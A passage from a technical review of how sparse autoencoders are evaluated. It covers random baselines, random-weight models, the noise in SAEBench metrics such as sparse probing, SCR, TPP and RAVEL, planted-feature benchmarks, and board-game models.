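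A probe on latents doesn't use the decoder, so freezing the decoder affects the probe only by changing what the encoder learns. The encoder can still learn when each latent should fire. The best frozen decoder also wasn't entirely arbitrary, because the researchers drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. The frozen encoder is therefore a more direct test of chance matches. It scored 0.083 below the trained SAE at this layer, 0.084 below at layer 19 and 0.053 below in Llama 3 8B.

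The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $d_0$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,v$$

where $v$ is any unit vector at right angles to $d_0$. In 2,304 dimensions, a random $d_0$ is almost at right angles to any given feature, so training can point $v$ at that feature and give $d$ a similarity of about 0.6 with it. This is about thirty times the typical similarity between random directions, and roughly what the main "starts with S" latent had with its probe in Chanin and colleagues' work on absorption. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* calculates that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of matching an arbitrary feature exactly. That is correct, but a latent can be useful without an exact match.

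Even so, a random encoder did much better than guessing. The paper attributes this to the size of the dictionary, but size alone may not explain it. In the earlier example, the best of 73,728 random directions would have an AUROC of 0.63, only slightly above the 0.61 for the best of 2,304 entries. Averaging over tokens could matter more. If a concept such as "this text is in French" shifts all 128 tokens of a text, and the noise on each token is independent, averaging cuts the noise by a factor of about 11. The best random direction and the best entry then both separate the classes almost perfectly. The effect would be smaller in practice because real noise isn't independent, but it suggests that a high score is least impressive for concepts that affect a whole text.

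In another version of the same paper's test on artificial activations, some features were much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common, while TopK recovered 43%. In this version, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times a feature is active. An SAE that recovered only these could do well on probes for common concepts while lacking the features for rare ones.

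An earlier version of the abstract concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The current abstract concludes only that existing metrics aren't enough to show that SAEs have learned meaningful features, and the paper now says that its findings aren't a verdict against SAEs. This narrower conclusion fits the results better, because a baseline that scores close to a trained SAE shows that the test is weak, but the SAE might still be good.

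### Models with random weights

One can also randomise the language model and train an ordinary SAE on it. A randomised model has no learned features for the SAE to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

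Scoring the latents by automatic labelling gave similar scores for random and trained models in many cases. In a control, each occurrence of a token got a new random embedding, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that the random models' latents were easy to describe because they responded to particular words. Heap and colleagues found further evidence when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as expected if the latents became more abstract, but remained low in random models.

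Commenters in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the results, also defended SAEs by arguing that very different latents can get similar scores, since latents that fire on one word are the easiest to describe. They noted that *Towards Monosemanticity* had already included a model with random weights, whose SAE produced many single-word latents and others that the researchers couldn't make sense of. Heap and colleagues claim only that average description scores don't distinguish SAEs on trained models from SAEs on random ones, not that SAEs on trained models find nothing more.

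Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a real model did clearly better at sparse probing than SAEs trained on a model with random weights. But probes on the full activations were still 84% accurate with the random model, compared with 94% for the trained one. Random layers scramble the input without destroying the information in it, so a probe can still detect which words a text contains, and those are often enough to identify its language or topic. On tasks like these, a probe can score 84% without using anything the model learned, so chance accuracy of 50% is a misleading baseline.

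### Useful probes and faithful representations

Whether SAEs are useful for probing is a different question from whether they represent the model faithfully. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage. In the earlier example of a concept made up of 100 features, a probe on the whole activation had an AUROC of 0.998. If a perfect SAE had one latent for each feature, a probe on 16 of those latents would score only 0.87. To separate the two questions, Kantamneni and colleagues suggest studying models trained on board games, where researchers know more about the true features.

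An unfaithful SAE can also produce the better probe. In the earlier example with two cues for harmful intent, the SAE dropped the misleading cue, which improved the probe's score on unfamiliar prompts.

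## Do probe scores track the quality of an SAE?

Researchers often use probe scores to choose between SAEs, so the scores need to meet several conditions besides beating a baseline. An SAE's score should stay nearly the same when someone repeats the test with a new random seed, and it should rise as the SAE trains. Scores should differ between SAEs by more than they fluctuate. Small choices, such as whether the probe may use one latent or two, shouldn't change which SAE scores highest. Where the true features are known, SAEs that recover them better should score higher.

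In 2026, Chanin checked SAEBench for these properties. Chanin also worked with Karvonen and colleagues on the paper that introduced the suite. The audit covers six evaluations: the default version of k-sparse probing, the sae-probes version, automatic labelling, two tests that remove latents and measure the effect on a probe, and RAVEL, which tests whether edits to latents change one fact without changing others.

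### Noise between repeated runs

Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, a Gemma Scope SAE with 65 thousand latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Only the random seed changed, so any spread in the scores came from the test itself. If single runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so the audit uses a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. A difference between two single runs is then reliable at the 95% level if it exceeds

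$$\Delta^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Default sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Default sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automatic labelling | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |

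With one latent, the default test needs a difference about nine times as large as sae-probes does. Chanin suggests this may be because sae-probes uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses the regularisation strength by cross-validation. The same tests were also the least noisy on three other public SAEs, although the standard deviations varied by up to a factor of two.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. The audit's formula gives about $2.3s$ with three runs of each SAE and $1.5s$ with five. The audit's text lists $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which don't follow from the formula. For the default test with one latent, averaging reduces the smallest reliable difference from 0.035 to about 0.020 with three runs and 0.013 with five.

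On the default test with one latent, a Gemma Scope SAE with 16 thousand latents averaged 0.756, and one for the same layer with 65 thousand averaged 0.722. With a single run of each, the measured difference could easily have been anywhere from 0.015 to 0.053, but five runs of each are enough to establish that the narrower SAE does better on this test. On sae-probes with one latent, however, both SAEs averaged 0.763. The two tests use different datasets and combine tokens differently, so a repeatable result on one may not hold on the other.

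These thresholds apply to two particular SAEs. Comparing two ways of training an SAE is harder, because retraining with a new seed produces a different SAE.

### Training progress and small design changes

Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at regular checkpoints to see whether scores rise with training. Scores rose throughout on both versions of sparse probing, on automatic labelling, and on RAVEL's "disentangle" measure.

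These four SAEs were deliberately very different, and sae-probes separated them fairly well. The spread between the SAEs' average scores was 5.4 to 6.6 times as large as the fluctuation between checkpoints, depending on the number of latents. This ratio was 2.8 to 4.2 for the default test and 14.2 for mean squared error.

Researchers often need to compare SAEs that differ in only one setting. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used, from one to four. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds and split the variance in each of 34 scores into parts due to the variant, the training seed and changes between checkpoints.

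The variant explained more than 20% of the variance in only seven of the 34 scores. Pure noise would reach that level less than once in a thousand times. This table shows five of the seven, followed by two scores below that level. The last column is the average rank correlation between different seeds' rankings of the four variants.

| Score | Share due to variant | Share due to training seed | Agreement between seeds |
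|---|---|---|---|
| Share of latents that ever fire | 0.78 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean squared error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| RAVEL, disentangle | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| sae-probes, 2 latents | 0.15 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Default sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.05 | 0.71 | −0.33 |

The other two of the seven are explained variance and the cosine similarity between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, which measure almost the same thing as mean squared error. The only tests of the latents themselves that passed are therefore sae-probes and RAVEL. But sae-probes passed only with one and five latents, and there is no obvious reason it should work with those numbers but not with two.

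RAVEL's place among the seven is doubtful. Chanin's noise baseline treats every checkpoint as independent, but all the checkpoints from one training run share the effects of that run's seed. An analysis of variance on the average score for each seed accounts for this by comparing the spread between variants with the spread expected from seeds alone. The ratio $F$ must exceed about 4.1 to be significant at the 5% level. $F$ is below 3 for RAVEL and at least 7 for both sae-probes scores. Chanin's method may also miss some useful scores, because it counts steady improvement during training as noise.

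The most reliable scores rank different variants first. The variant with one nested size had the best mean squared error in all three seeds, while the variant with two had the best sae-probes score with five latents. Repeating either test more often wouldn't show which test identifies the better variant.

### SAEs trained on planted features

When researchers build activations from features they chose, they can check each score against the right answer. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build artificial activations with 768 entries from 16,384 features, each with its own random direction. About 34 features are active at a time. Some are much more common than others, and 10,880 of them belong to trees in which a feature can be active only when its parent is, as a "golden retriever" feature would be active only when "dog" is. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number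 of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

Two scores measure how well an SAE recovers these features:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. It pairs each latent with a different planted feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs.
- The F1 score compares firing. It matches each latent to a planted feature and measures how accurately the latent fires when that feature is active, penalising both false alarms and misses.

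On this data, the SAEs that reconstruct best don't recover the features best. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but did poorly on MCC and F1. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both despite poor reconstruction. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same number of features into fewer dimensions, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained even more variance but recovered the features less well. So choosing a design by mean squared error, which was the steadiest score in the tests on Gemma, would give the wrong one here.

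Logistic regressions trained on $x$ detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the latents of the best SAEs. The comparison favours the probes because they had labels and a tuned cut-off for each feature. A latent counted as firing whenever it was above zero. But the result shows that the activations contain nearly all the information needed to detect these features, so the latents could in principle do better.

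Chanin used this data to test sparse probing. He trained 35 SAEs (five designs at seven L0 values each) and tested them on 92 tasks. Some tasks were to detect a single planted feature. Others were to detect combinations, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", to imitate human concepts that don't match a single feature. Chanin assumed that an SAE with 4,096 latents would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. Tasks about rarer features therefore served as a negative control, because a score that measures how well the SAE learned its features shouldn't depend on features it never learned.

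These are the rank correlations between probe accuracy and MCC across the 35 SAEs:

| Task | 1 latent | 4 latents | 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Combination of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Combination of common and rare features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| One rare feature (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Combination of rare features (control) | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

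With 35 SAEs, correlations beyond about 0.33 in either direction are unlikely to be due to chance. For common features, every correlation between sparse probing scores and how well an SAE's directions match the planted ones exceeds this threshold, so sparse probing tracks that match. It tracks F1 less well, with correlations mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, and one of −0.22 for single common features with 16 latents. A probe's cut-off is fitted to the data, so a latent can fire weakly when it shouldn't without lowering the probe's score, but F1 counts every such firing as an error.

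The controls are imperfect because their scores correlated with F1 (−0.25 to −0.58). SAEs with more accurate latents tended to do worse on rare features. L0 might explain this, since F1 fell as L0 rose in most designs, and more active latents may preserve more information about rare features. For one rare feature, the correlation between probe score and MCC rose from 0.23 to about 0.7 in two other versions of the data, one where all features were more common and one where their strengths varied more. Chanin suggests that when rare features are active often enough, a probe can detect them through latents for related features. A high probe score therefore doesn't prove that the SAE has a latent for the concept.

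Sparse probing also stops distinguishing better SAEs from worse ones long before they are perfect. When probes used 16 latents to detect a single common feature, almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This probably explains why the correlation for single features drops to 0.49 at 16 latents, while the correlation for the harder combinations keeps rising.

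### Scores based on removing latents

SAEBench also contains two scores that use a probe to measure the effect of an edit. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced both in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They train a probe on the model's activations, set some latents to zero and apply the probe to the SAE's output. They rank latents by how far each latent's decoder direction points along the probe's direction, multiplied by the difference in the latent's average value between positive and negative examples.

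Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether an SAE can help to correct a biased probe. For example, a probe learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender instead of profession. The researcher removes the $N$ latents most associated with gender and tests the probe on equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The score is

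$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where $A_{\text{biased}}$ and $A_{\text{removed}}$ are the probe's accuracy before and after the removal, and $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data. If accuracy rises from 60% to 78% and the unbiased probe gets 90%, SCR is 0.6.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with one probe for each of several related classes, such as four professions. The researcher removes the $N$ latents that matter most to one probe and measures how much accuracy each probe loses. The score for that class is the loss in its own probe minus the average loss in the others. If removing the nurse latents lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 5, the score is 0.20. The final TPP score is the average over classes.

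Chanin recommends against using either TPP or SCR, partly because the scores are noisy. With 10 latents removed, TPP averaged only 0.025 on the Gemma Scope SAE. Its standard deviation was 0.010, which implies that two single runs would have to differ by 0.039, more than the average score, for the difference to be reliable. SCR averaged 0.174 with a smallest reliable difference of 0.031, so it can still detect large differences.

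SCR and TPP scores can also fall as an SAE trains. In all four SAEs that Chanin trained for 1.5 billion tokens, TPP fell during training when 50 or more latents were removed but rose when 10 were removed. With 10 removed, SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Karvonen and colleagues had found in 2024 that both scores improved with training on average, even with 50 latents removed.

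The two findings are compatible. In the 2024 experiments, SAEs reached about 85% of their final SCR score in the first 20 million tokens of training. Chanin measured the trend only after the first 100 million, so the scores may rise quickly and then slowly decline. Given the early rise, the later decline does not imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, as Chanin claims. In one of the audit's own tests, SCR was 0.208 for a trained SAE and about zero for one with random weights.

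The planted features produced these rank correlations with MCC:

| Score | 10 latents removed | 100 removed | 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, common features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

TPP tracked MCC better on the control than on the features the SAEs were meant to learn. With 10 latents removed, SCR did about as well as sparse probing, but with 500 removed it gave better SAEs lower scores. Even with 10 removed, it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the planted features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

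A possible explanation is that removing a fixed number of latents gives higher scores to SAEs that spread a concept over many latents. Suppose one SAE represents gender with a single latent and another spreads it over 50. Removing 50 latents from the first deletes gender and 49 other latents, some of which the probe may need to recognise professions, whereas removing 50 from the second deletes little besides gender. The worse SAE therefore gets the higher score. The same effect would lower the scores of SAEs that concentrate concepts in fewer latents as they train. Choosing $N$ separately for each SAE could test this conjecture.

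The evidence against SCR is weaker when 10 latents are removed than when 500 are. Chanin reports that the 10-latent version's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across altered versions of the artificial data, and treats this as a sign of fragility. But each altered version had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation across five SAEs has a standard deviation of 0.5 when there is no relationship, so the −0.10 could easily be chance.

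Karvonen and colleagues had themselves called the choice of $N$ an open problem and advised treating both scores only as additional evidence within a broader evaluation. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) still uses TPP to compare an SAE with a dictionary that needs no training, and reports that the dictionary removes concepts more cleanly when the number of removed latents is largest. Chanin's results make this advantage hard to interpret if that number is 50 or more, as it is in much of SAEBench's range. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which Chanin co-wrote, instead compares SAEs using sparse probing, RAVEL and SynthSAEBench.

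Abandoning both scores has a cost, because they can detect a fault that sparse probing can't. Chanin scrambled a Gemma Scope SAE's decoder, so that each latent had the wrong direction, and also built an SAE with random weights and the same L0. A smaller version of the tests gave these averages over three runs:

| SAE | Default sparse probing | sae-probes | TPP | SCR | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
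| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.046 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Scrambled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.004 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

Scrambling an SAE's decoder ruins the reconstruction but doesn't affect a probe on the latents, because the probe doesn't use the decoder. SCR and RAVEL scores fell sharply after the scrambling. The TPP score also fell, but it varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.029 for the original SAE) that the drop is weak evidence by itself. Someone who wants to use an SAE to change a model's behaviour therefore needs a test that involves the decoder, and RAVEL has the fewest known problems of these three.

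### Board-game models

SynthSAEBench tests only what its designers built into it, and its features are all straight directions that combine by addition. Real models may not work like this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, since an SAE design that fails under these ideal conditions is unlikely to succeed on a real model, though one that passes could still fail there. The audit also couldn't test automatic labelling or RAVEL on planted features, because both require real language. Its experiments on training and on small design changes used only Gemma 2 2B.

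Models trained on board games are a compromise, because they learn their own representations but researchers know much of what those should contain. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced the best-known example, a small language model that learns to predict legal Othello moves from lists of previous moves. It used Othello because the game has fairly simple rules but too many possible games to memorise. The model's input never includes the board, but probes can recover the positions of the discs from its activations.

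Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 SAEs on an Othello model and as many on a chess model. They listed simple properties of the board, such as "there is a white knight on f3", which gave 768 properties for chess and 128 for Othello. For chess they added strategic ones, such as whether a piece is pinned. Their coverage score finds the best single latent for each property $g$ in the list $\mathcal{G}$ and averages the results:

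$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{i,\,t}\, F_1(z_i > t\,z_i^{\max};\ g)$$

Here $z_i^{\max}$ is the largest value that latent $i$ reaches, and the cut-off $t$ ranges from 0 to 0.9.

Their other score, board reconstruction, allows several latents to share a property. For each property, they use 1,000 games to find every latent that fires only when the property is present at least 95% of the time. In another 1,000 games, they predict the property whenever any of these latents fires, then compare the predicted board with the real one. Suppose ten latents each fire on a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, and nowhere else. The best single latent has an F1 of only 0.18, but the ten together have an F1 of 1.0. Comparing the two scores shows whether an SAE lacks a property or represents it across many latents, without training a new classifier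 on the latents.

Karvonen and colleagues found latents that detected particular pieces, threats to a queen and pins with over 95% precision. They acknowledge that both scores depend on researchers' ideas about which properties matter. Even a property that obviously matters to the game may not match how the model represents it.

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) recounts, for example, that the first probes to read the board from the Othello model's activations were nonlinear. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes also worked if the labels distinguished the player's own discs from the opponent's instead of black from white. Black is the player to move on about half the turns, so a perfect latent for "my disc is on this square" would be almost useless for predicting "a black disc is on this square". An SAE could therefore score badly with one set of labels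 and well with the other.

Du and colleagues also compared SAEs with linear probes at every layer of an Othello model. Probe accuracy generally increased with depth. The SAEs' best latents for detecting discs formed clearer patterns on the Othello board, with corners and edges prominent in layer 1 and central squares in later layers. Du and colleagues conclude that SAEs offer more robust and better separated features.

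The comparison doesn't show which method detects the board better, because it measures something different for each. For the SAEs, Du and colleagues counted how often each square appeared among latents with an AUROC above 0.7, which can still mean ranking nearly 30% of pairs in the wrong order. For the probes, they counted the model's neurons whose weights pointed in a similar direction to the probe.

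Du and colleagues also looked for latents that detect stable discs, which no later move can flip, and found the most in layers 2 to 4. The latents varied between two seeds, and the researchers suggest that some might detect simpler properties, such as an occupied corner. A corner disc is always stable, so a latent that detects whether a corner is occupied would get a perfect score for stability on that square.

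Results from board games may also not carry over to language models. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that an Othello model used far more dictionary features at once than language models do. In some late layers, L0 was close to 128, the number of entries in the activation. An SAE design might work well on the Othello model because it handles dense activations well, which would help less in a language model.

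### Testing the reconstruction gap

Chanin's audit tested probes on latents but not the reconstruction gap, so its favourable results for sae-probes don't show that the gap is reliable. The gap could be noisier because it is a difference between two scores, or less noisy if both probes use the same examples and tend to make the same errors. Running both probes with several seeds on one SAE would settle this with little compute.

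Researchers could use SynthSAEBench to test directly whether the gap detects missing features. They could train probes for each planted feature on $x$ and on $\hat{x}$, then compare the gap with how well the SAE's best latent matches that feature. If it does, the gap should be close to zero for features the SAE has learned and larger for the rest. It might still be small for some missing features, because a probe on $\hat{x}$ could detect them through related features, as seems to have happened with rare features in the audit.

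The scrambled decoder would be a useful control. A transferred probe should do badly on its output, since nearly every latent contributes the wrong direction. A retrained probe might do fairly well, because the output is still a linear function of the same latents and the probe can learn the new directions. If so, the retrained gap could be small even when the decoder is useless for editing the model.

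Matching Pursuit SAEs would be a harder test. They reconstruct the artificial activations best but recover the planted features poorly, so their gap may be small for most features. Ranking SAEs by their average gap could then put them first, as explained variance does.
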